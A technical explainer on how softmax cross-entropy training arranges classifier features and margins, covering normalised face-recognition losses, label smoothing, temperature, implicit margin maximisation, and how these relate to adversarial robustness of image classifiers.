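# How softmax cross-entropy training arranges learned features, and what this means for class separation and adversarial robustness

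## Features, logits, the softmax loss and adversarial examples

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of C classes, such as "cat" or "truck". In nearly all of these networks, a stack of nonlinear layers turns the input x into a list of numbers called the feature vector, z = h(x), and a single linear layer then turns z into one score per class. Engineers usually train the whole network with the softmax cross-entropy loss. This loss is computed from the scores, so it affects the features indirectly, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting arrangement of features is a good one. The disagreement matters because changing an image by an amount too small to notice can make an ordinary classifier misclassify it.

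The map h is what separates deep networks from earlier methods. Traditional machine learning often worked from a fixed collection of features, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, point out, whereas a deep network fits h to the data together with the final layer. That final layer has an output weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k. The score of class k, its logit, is

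s_k = w_k · z + b_k

and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. With the output weights stacked as the rows of a matrix W, the full list of logits is Wz + b. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_C)]

For a training example whose correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of y. Dividing through by exp(s_y) gives a second form:

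L = −log p_y = log[1 + sum over j ≠ y of exp(s_j − s_y)]

The loss is 0.69 at p_y = 0.5 and 0.01 at p_y = 0.99. It never reaches zero, because the exponentials of the other logits stay positive. Training therefore keeps lowering the loss after the network has classified every training image correctly. In this late phase, Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse, in which each class's features shrink towards a single point.

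### A worked example with three classes

Consider an example with three classes and two-dimensional feature vectors. The output weights are w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1) and w_3 = (−1, −1), the biases are 0, 0 and 1, and h maps an image to z = (2, 1).

| Class | w_k · z + b_k | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.721 | 0.327 |
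| 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.265 | 1.327 |
| 3 | −3 + 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.013 | 4.327 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 10.243, gives the probabilities. The network predicts class 1. If class 1 is correct, the logit margin (the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit) is 2 − 1 = 1.

Adding 5 to every logit makes them 7, 6 and 3 and multiplies each exponential by the same factor, about 148. The factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. Any other constant would cancel in the same way, because the second form of the loss contains only differences between logits. In this example, exp(1 − 2) + exp(−2 − 2) = 0.386, and the loss is log(1 + 0.386) = 0.327. Adding the same vector to all three output weights also leaves the loss unchanged, because for any given z it shifts every logit by the same amount. This property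 is central to the criticism of the loss in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, where Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that a loss that depends only on the relative values of the logits cannot directly supervise the features.

Predicting the class with the largest logit also determines the shape of each class's region in feature space. With z = (u, v), class 1 has a larger logit than class 2 where u > v, and a larger logit than class 3 where 2u + v > 1. Each inequality defines a half-plane, and the region of class 1 is their overlap, a wedge with its corner at (1/3, 1/3), where all three logits are equal. With C classes and more dimensions, each region is an overlap of C − 1 half-spaces, so it is convex and has flat faces. If two feature vectors are in class 1's region, so is every point on the line segment between them. The corresponding set of images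 need not be convex, because h is nonlinear. It can be thin and folded, with images that the network assigns to other classes very close by.

The feature margin of a feature vector is its distance in feature space to the nearest decision boundary. For z = (2, 1), that boundary is the line u = v, and the distance is the logit margin divided by the length of w_1 − w_2, or 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. (The boundary with class 3 is 1.79 away.) The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. An attacker who alters images has to make a change at least this large. The worked example doesn't give the input margin, because it starts from the output of h.

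### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that input margins can be tiny even in accurate networks. Given an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to that class while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found a misclassified image that looked nearly identical to the original for every sample they tried. They called these images adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an average adversarial distortion of 0.065 per pixel reduced a small network with two hidden layers to 0% accuracy on its training images. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1,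 the same network had 100% accuracy.

A short calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) accounts for much of this difference. It uses a linear score w · x and lets each of the n input values change by at most ε. An attacker who changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times n times the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows in proportion to n, while the change to each value stays small. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can raise the score by about 96 times the average weight size. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of similar size the score typically changes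 by less than twice the average weight size.

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The perturbation δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers choose such limits so that the true label should stay the same for every permitted change. They add that resistance to changes this small is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Their threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker, is "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the network completely, including its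 weights.

With that knowledge, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves any value that passes the limit back to it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close to one another. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, though it cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients fail to reach.

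### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most successful defence turns the attack into a source of training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on gradient-sign examples, which they generated afresh as the network changed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The protection was narrow, however. Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, networks that had trained on one-step examples had no resistance to PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead and wrote adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

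minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples it produces. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack took seven steps, so each training update needed seven extra gradient computations.

The method also needs bigger networks. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with a drawing of points that a straight line can separate. Around each point they draw a square, which represents all the permitted changes to that input. The straight line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more crooked boundary avoids them all. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though those networks could learn the task from clean images.

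Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they have tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could cause more errors. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after one gradient-sign step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

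To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues run the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, on every network in their leaderboard, RobustBench. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and an attack that needs no gradients. Each attack after the first runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed. The leaderboard excludes networks with random components or zero gradients, because randomness and zero gradients often make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For example, a listed network with an added component called MeanSparse keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that component.

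Ordinary training gives no protection at this limit. The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry, an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, using 300 million synthetic training images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher accuracies, 95.76% and 74.97%, for a different type of network, also adversarially trained on synthetic images. Most robust networks are well short of this. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 of them on the same benchmark. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinarily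 trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

### The question about geometry

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on clean images. Pang and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, which is to keep the clean training images and replace the loss. They argue that softmax cross-entropy spreads the features too thinly, and that a loss that packs each class densely around a fixed centre would make robust boundaries easier to learn. Papyan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of cross-entropy. They say that long training with it already arranges the classes compactly and symmetrically, and they list better robustness among the benefits of this arrangement.

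Recent papers still disagree about whether compact, well-separated classes bring robustness. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) supports the idea and offers a layer-by-layer training method to produce such classes. *CCAR* (2026) criticises cross-entropy for not determining the length of the feature vectors or their spread across dimensions, and connects this freedom to adversarial vulnerability. *CÆNL* (2026) treats robustness as a separate empirical question that cannot be settled by showing that clean features are compact.

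This dispute conflates two questions, whether softmax cross-entropy places the classes well in feature space and whether that placement determines how well a classifier withstands attack. In the three-class example, z has a feature margin of 0.71. Whether an attacker can cross that distance by changing each colour value in the image by at most 8/255 depends on how far h moves the features when the image changes, and neither the output weights nor the position of z determines that.

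## How the loss moves a feature vector and the output weights

In the three-class example, z stays at (2, 1). During training it moves, and so do the output weights, because gradient descent changes every parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps depend on the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit:

∂L/∂s_l = p_l − 1[l = y]

Here 1[l = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The derivative is therefore the softmax probability of class l minus the probability that the label calls for. Since s_l = w_l · z + b_l, the chain rule gives the gradients for the feature vector and for each output weight:

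∂L/∂z = sum over l of (p_l − 1[l = y]) w_l = sum over l of p_l (w_l − w_y)

∂L/∂w_l = (p_l − 1[l = y]) z

The two expressions for ∂L/∂z are equal because the probabilities add up to one.

### Pulls and pushes

A gradient descent step adds a multiple of w_y to z and subtracts a multiple of every other output weight. *FedDr+* (2024), a paper on federated learning, calls these effects pulling and pushing. The push from each wrong class is proportional to that class's probability. The pull towards w_y is proportional to 1 − p_y, which *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes as the share of responsibility for the example that the correct class still lacks. A step also moves w_y towards z and the other output weights away from z, as Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) point out in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*.

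If class 1 is correct in the example, the gradient for z is (−0.292, 0.252). With the output weights fixed, a gradient step of size 1 moves z from (2, 1) to (2.292, 0.748) and lowers the loss from 0.327 to 0.204. Most of the movement comes from class 2, which has a probability of 26.5%, compared with 1.3% for class 3. For the output weights, the same step size adds (0.557, 0.279) to w_1 and subtracts (0.531, 0.265) from w_2 and (0.026, 0.013) from w_3. These changes add up to zero, as they do for every example, so the loss never moves the average of the output weights. If class 3 were correct instead, the gradient for z would be about 5.5 times as long.

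In a real network, the optimiser moves z only by changing the parameters of h. This moves the features of all images at once, so z follows the computed direction only roughly.

The pull acts along the direction of w_y and continues even after z reaches the point w_y, weakening only as confidence grows. The length of the gradient for z is at most 1 − p_y times the largest distance between w_y and another output weight, so it goes to zero as p_y approaches one. Yuan, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization*, conclude that an example stops helping the network learn that example's features once the network classifies it confidently. The example then does little more to make its class compact or better separated.

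### Why the loss never reaches zero

Suppose there are 10 classes, the nine wrong logits are equal, and the logit margin is m. The loss is then log(1 + 9e^−m).

| Logit margin m | Loss | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The loss stays above zero at every finite margin m and keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for a linear layer on fixed, separable features, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate brings the loss towards zero. As it does, the length of the weights and every logit margin go to infinity, while the direction of the weights converges to that of a maximum-margin classifier.

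In a deep network, the features can grow as well. Without biases, doubling the length of z doubles every logit. A margin of 5 becomes 10, and the loss falls from 0.059 to 0.0004, although z still points in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues prove the general case. For a correctly classified example, every difference s_j − s_y is negative, and lengthening z makes all of them more negative, so the loss falls. For a misclassified example, at least one difference is positive, so the loss eventually rises without limit as z lengthens.

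### Length and angle

Without the bias, a logit is a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

s_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. The length of z affects how confident the prediction is, but not which class has the largest logit. The common length of the output weights has the same effect on all inputs at once, and doubling every output weight while halving every feature vector leaves all the logits unchanged. Only differences in length between output weights can shift a boundary, which lies where ‖w_1‖ cos θ_1 = ‖w_2‖ cos θ_2. These differences tend to be small. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Towards the Largest Margins*, found that the longest output weight was less than 1.3 times as long as the shortest in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The predicted class therefore depends mostly on angles.

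The loss depends on both the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so length can make up for poor angles. If two output weights of length 1 are only 10° apart, a feature vector needs a length of at least 57 to get a logit margin of 10, which gives a loss of 0.00005. If the weights point in opposite directions, a length of 5 gives the same margin and loss. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that unless both the features and the output weights have fixed lengths, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero while the angle between the two closest output weights is arbitrarily small. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such small angles. In their CIFAR-10 network, the smallest angle between output weights after ordinary training was 81.7°, not far below the maximum of 96.4° for ten classes.

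Face recognition researchers considered this freedom a defect. *CosFace* (Wang et al., 2018) argues that training makes the features of easy images much longer than those of hard ones, and that this weakens the pressure on the angles. But *MagFace* (2021) found almost no relationship between feature length and loss on the training images of a face network after softmax training.

### Contours and cone-shaped regions

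If all biases are zero, the class with the largest logit depends on the direction of z and not its length, because multiplying z by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number. Each class's region in feature space is then a cone with its tip at the origin. In the three-class example, the corner of class 1's wedge lies away from the origin because class 3 has a bias of 1.

Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, tested whether trained networks have such regions. They moved each correctly classified feature vector towards the origin in 100 equal steps and recorded the first step at which the predicted class changed. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the average was step 99.9 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The lowest average among their networks was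 90.0, for a small transformer on ImageNet. Biases had little influence. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, their average absolute value was 0.009, and removing them would have changed about 0.05% of a class's correct predictions on average. When they limited the features to two dimensions, one of the ten classes depended on its bias and had a round region near the origin, probably because two dimensions left too little room for ten distinct directions.

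Within a cone, the contours of equal loss are nearly flat. Pang and colleagues derive this by keeping only the wrong class with the highest logit, j, which gives L ≈ log[1 + exp(s_j − s_y)]. This approximation depends only on s_y − s_j, so its contours are hyperplanes parallel to the boundary between the two classes. Each tenfold reduction in the loss requires about 2.3 more units of logit margin, so successive tenfold reductions move the contour away from the boundary in equal steps. The contours bend where several wrong classes have similarly high logits. The loss approaches its lowest value only infinitely far out, and two feature vectors with the same loss can be very far apart on a flat contour, which is the starting point of Pang and colleagues' theorem on sample density.

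Zou, Su and colleagues note in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that the feature vector usually has more dimensions than there are classes. With 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes, z can move any distance in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any probability. They conjecture, but don't prove, that these unbounded regions and a nonlinear h together make it possible to turn almost any image into an adversarial example. Moving z along such a direction never changes the predicted class, so the conjecture depends on how h transforms small changes in the image.

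### What limits growth in practice

Weight decay is the most direct way to limit how long the weights and features grow. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights, whose gradient shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. As the weights grow, the margin increases and the loss gradient weakens, while the shrinkage gets stronger, so the two balance at a finite length. Penalizing only the output weights would not be enough, because the features could grow longer to compensate. Engineers usually apply weight decay to the layers that compute z as well.

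Normalisation layers affect the length of the features. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate to a standard spread across a batch of images and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Pang and colleagues give this as one reason why features don't move to infinity. Another is that distance grows slowly as the loss falls. But the learned factor can weaken the limit. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues note in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) that if weight decay doesn't apply to this factor, extra decay on the final layer of a network with batch normalisation has no explicit regularising effect, although it still alters the course of training.

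Finite training time also limits the logit margin m. With one strong wrong class j and fixed output weights, a step of size η increases m by about η‖w_y − w_j‖² e^−m once m is large. Each additional unit of margin then takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, so even very long training produces only moderate margins.

Limiting growth changes the arrangement of the features as well as their scale. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or penalties. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance overall. Ordinary softmax training had the lowest separation, 0.349. Stronger weight decay on the final layer raised separation to 0.572 and accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%.

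### Fixing the lengths

Some face-recognition researchers removed length from the loss altogether. Their systems have to compare people who were not in the training data, usually by the cosine between two feature vectors, so a loss that can fall through greater length is a poor match for the task. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa restricted the feature vectors to a sphere of fixed radius. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017), in *SphereFace*, introduced an angular softmax loss that fixes the length of the output weights instead. NormFace, as *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) recounts, fixed both lengths but had no margin. CosFace and ArcFace, which Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, presented, fix both and add a margin. The losses differ in the logit that they use for the correct class during training:

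| Loss | Logit of the correct class | Fixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | ‖z‖ cos(aθ_y) | output weights |
| NormFace | s cos θ_y | both |
| CosFace | s (cos θ_y − a) | both |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ_y + a) | both |

Here a is a preset margin and s is a scale. The wrong classes keep their ordinary cosine logits. In CosFace, for instance, the correct cosine has to exceed every other cosine by the margin a before the example counts as correctly classified in the loss. This leaves a gap between classes at test time, when the margin is removed. SphereFace multiplies the angle instead. According to *A Survey of Face Recognition*, training with this angular loss alone converges poorly, so SphereFace mixes it with ordinary softmax. According to Wang and colleagues, SphereFace's margin also shrinks with the angle and vanishes when the angle is zero.

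The scale s is the inverse of the temperature τ, by which some versions of softmax divide the logits. It is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1. With 10 classes, both lengths equal to 1 and s = 1, the largest logit margin that all the classes can have at once is 10/9, and the loss can't fall below 1.38 even for a perfect arrangement. With s = 10, the loss can fall to about 0.0001. Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for s that increases with the number of classes. For a probability of 0.999 at the class centres, s must be at least 8.2 for 10 classes and 13.8 for 1,000.

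Once the lengths are fixed, the loss has a minimum at a definite arrangement of feature vectors and output weights. Zhou and colleagues prove that this arrangement is the same for NormFace, CosFace, ArcFace and a version of SphereFace with fixed feature lengths, provided that the classes are equal in size and outnumber the feature dimensions by at most one. Every feature vector coincides with the output weight of its class, and every pair of output weights has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spread possible for C classes.

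Actual training often stopped far from this arrangement. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between output weights in NormFace was 94.4° at s = 10, 74.3° at s = 20 and 36.5° at s = 64, with accuracy close to 94% each time. In CosFace, the angle fell from 96.0° to 64.1° over the same range. At large s, the gradient probably fades before the angles have spread, because at s = 64 a difference of only 0.16 between two cosines gives a logit margin of 10. Fixing the lengths was meant to prevent this problem, but a large scale brings it back. When Zhou and colleagues added a term that rewards the margin directly, the angle in NormFace at s = 64 rose to 93.9°.

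Kornblith and colleagues saw the same effect on ImageNet. They used a loss like NormFace with an added bias for each class, and class separation rose from 0.236 to 0.770 when s was lowered from 100 to 12.5. Accuracy stopped improving well before separation did. The better separated features were also less useful for new tasks. A linear classifier that used them to recognise car models scored 25.7%, compared with 62.9% for one that used the less separated features.

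Later comparisons found little difference between the losses. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) trained networks with many losses under equal conditions. The nearest neighbour of a test image belonged to the right class in 75.7% of cases with plain normalised softmax, 75.8% with CosFace and 76.2% with ArcFace. Some methods use feature length instead of removing it. *MagFace* uses it to indicate how good a face image is. Yuan and colleagues added a reward for longer features to ordinary softmax, which increased the average length from 317 to 489 and the accuracy from 88.6% to 89.4% in a small MNIST network.

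Wang and colleagues describe CosFace as more robust than normalised softmax because a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to cause an error. Their argument concerns perturbations of the feature vector, whereas an attacker perturbs the image. Kornblith and colleagues found that different losses produced clearly different features only in the last third of the network, from about the thirteenth block onwards. They used clean images, but their result raises the possibility that a new loss rearranges the final features while most of h responds to small changes in the image much as before.

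### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets without constraining the vector lengths. With a smoothing factor α and K classes, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each wrong class. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is then the predicted probability for that class minus its target. If the predicted probability of the correct class exceeds its target, the derivative for that logit becomes positive, and a gradient descent step reduces the margin.

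Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss in terms of the logit margins M_i = s_y − s_i:

L = log[1 + sum over i ≠ y of exp(−M_i)] + (α/K) × sum over i ≠ y of M_i

The added term grows with the margins, so the minimum lies at a finite point. If all the margins are equal, it lies at m = log[1 + K(1 − α)/α]. The logits that Fu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 match this closely:

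| α | Margin at the minimum | Measured range of logits | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

Lengthening a feature vector therefore helps only up to a point.

Park and colleagues tested how soft labels change the features and whether they make a network more robust. They trained ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with ordinary labels and with three kinds of soft labels: label smoothing with α = 0.1; Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. They measured the root mean square (RMS) of the feature vector's entries and the vector's cosine with the class centre, the point of lowest loss for the class, which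 they found by gradient descent. To test robustness, they attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255.

| Network | Labels | Accuracy | Feature RMS | Cosine with centre | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50 | label smoothing | 77.1% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 61.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 76.6% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 55.0% |
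| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 78.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 55.2% |
| Swin-T | ordinary | 75.8% | 1.38 | 0.36 | 83.9% |
| Swin-T | label smoothing | 76.3% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 79.0% |
| Swin-T | Mixup | 78.2% | 0.66 | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| Swin-T | CutMix | 78.7% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 77.1% |

Label smoothing shortened the typical feature vector in ResNet-50, which has 2,048 feature dimensions, from about 28 to 13. Shorter features also make predictions less confident. With label smoothing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy in ResNet-50 fell from 0.074 to 0.042, but Mixup and CutMix lowered confidence too far and left gaps of 0.202 and 0.169. In three other pairs of published networks, the network with stronger regularisation also had shorter features, and fewer attacks on it succeeded.

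Park and colleagues attribute the lower attack success to the angles. For a feature vector z near the class centre, the gradient of the loss points towards the origin, so the attack moves z down the middle of its cone. For a poorly aligned feature vector, the gradient points sideways, across the nearest boundary. The Mixup results fit this explanation badly. In ResNet-50, Mixup reduced attack success more than the other two methods did, but the average cosine stayed at 0.27. A more basic objection is that the explanation describes where one particular attack pushes the features. An attacker who maximises the logit of a single wrong class doesn't have to push z towards the origin.

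### Soft labels and temperature under stronger attacks

The study reports no success rates for attacks stronger than the one-step method. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compared one-step accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack and found that the two rise together, except in networks with masked gradients, where following the gradient no longer leads an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Label smoothing can mask gradients in this way. Park and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues as evidence that soft labels improve robustness, but Fu and colleagues concluded that the robustness from label smoothing is not real.

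Fu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing (α = 0.9) and no adversarial examples, again at 8/255. Its accuracy was 94.7% on clean images and 74.8% under twenty steps of PGD, compared with 51.2% under PGD for an adversarially trained network. It dropped to 6.9% under one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting versions of PGD and to 0.15% under an attack that restarts from twenty varied points, while the adversarially trained network kept 49% under both. PGD examples made for an ordinary network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%, but the adversarially trained network's only to 85.2%. Adversarial examples for the smoothed network therefore existed within the permitted limit, but PGD on that network had failed to find them. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that label smoothing can hide adversarial examples in this way even when it is part of adversarial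 training.

Fu and colleagues' results mean that a one-step attack can't establish that the smaller gains in the regularisation study are real. They don't prove the gains false, because the smoothing in this experiment was much heavier than the α = 0.1 that Park and colleagues used, and Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect on PGD only above 0.3.

Training at a high temperature means dividing the logits by a large τ. This spreads the probability more evenly over the wrong classes, so z moves away from all of their output weights instead of mainly the nearest one. Xuan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at different temperatures and attacked it at τ = 1. Under twenty steps of PGD, accuracy was 0% for the network trained at τ = 1, 0.56% at τ = 10 and 91.1% at τ = 30. Under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, the network trained at τ = 30 kept only 43.4% accuracy. Xuan and colleagues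 acknowledge that such networks have no robustness against attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong class.

They explain the high accuracy under PGD by weak gradients and the lack of a clear direction towards any one class. Rounding probably matters too. If a network reaches a margin of 10 after its logits are divided by 30, its logit margin at τ = 1 is 300, and the wrong classes have probabilities around e^−300. These round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow. At τ = 10, the margin would be about 100, close to where rounding to zero begins, which would fit the sudden jump in accuracy between τ = 10 and τ = 30.

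## Margin in feature space under gradient descent

Scaling up the output weights and biases together increases the logit margin without moving the decision boundaries, so a large logit margin does not guarantee a large feature margin. The feature margin depends on the direction in which the output weights grow.

The simplest case has two classes and fixed feature vectors. The label y_i is 1 if example i belongs to class 1 and −1 if it belongs to class 2. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is w · z + b, where w = w_1 − w_2 and b = b_1 − b_2. The decision boundary is where this difference is zero, and the softmax cross-entropy loss becomes the logistic loss, log[1 + exp(−y_i(w · z_i + b))].

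If a hyperplane separates the two classes, its margin is its distance from the closest training feature. The hard margin, γ, is the largest margin that any hyperplane can have. To find it, scale w and b so that the closest features have scores of 1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w · z_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i

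This is the problem that a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) solves. The features closest to the boundary are its support vectors.

### Why gradient descent favours a wide margin

The logistic loss contains no term for distance, so the convergence to a maximum-margin direction that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* needs an explanation. For a separator without a bias, their theorem gives the weights after t steps as

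w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ solves the SVM problem with b fixed at zero. The starting point doesn't matter, and neither does the step size if it is small enough.

The reason is the exponential in the loss. Once an example has a high score, its contribution to the gradient is roughly exp(−score). Suppose one feature has a score of 1 and another a score of 2. Lengthening w tenfold makes the scores 10 and 20, and the first feature contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second. Eventually almost all the gradient comes from the support vectors, so w turns towards a weighted sum of them, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, which is the form of the SVM solution. With more than two classes, gradient descent minimises the sum of the squared lengths of all output weights, subject to the correct logit exceeding every other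 logit by at least 1.

The margin approaches its maximum slowly. Over t gradient steps, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold and the gap roughly halves. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with an unregularised convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights make the network's remaining wrong predictions more confident.

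Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which every layer is trained. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is all the parameters. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction in which the parameters settle satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin, which are the standard first-order conditions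 for an optimum, but it may not be the global maximum.

The margin grows slowly here too. In an MNIST experiment by Lyu and Li, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and about 0.0012 when the learning rate rose as the loss fell. The distance from training and test images to the decision boundary also increased noticeably.

### The cost of including the bias

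The formula for w(t) has no bias, but most classifiers have one. The usual way to include it is to append a constant 1 to every feature vector and treat b as one more weight. Gradient descent then maximises the margin in this enlarged space, so it minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal et al., 2019) argues that the extra b² can leave a classifier with a very small margin.

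Their Theorem 1 concerns features that have some coordinates in common. Suppose that r_1, r_2 and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that every training feature z, whatever its class, has the same coordinate Δ_k along r_k. If the classes are separable, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss yields a margin of at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B² × sum over k of Δ_k²)

Here γ is the hard margin. B is the bias that gradient descent reaches, with w and b scaled so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2. The sum is the squared length of the offset that all features share. If either B or the offset is zero, the bound equals γ.

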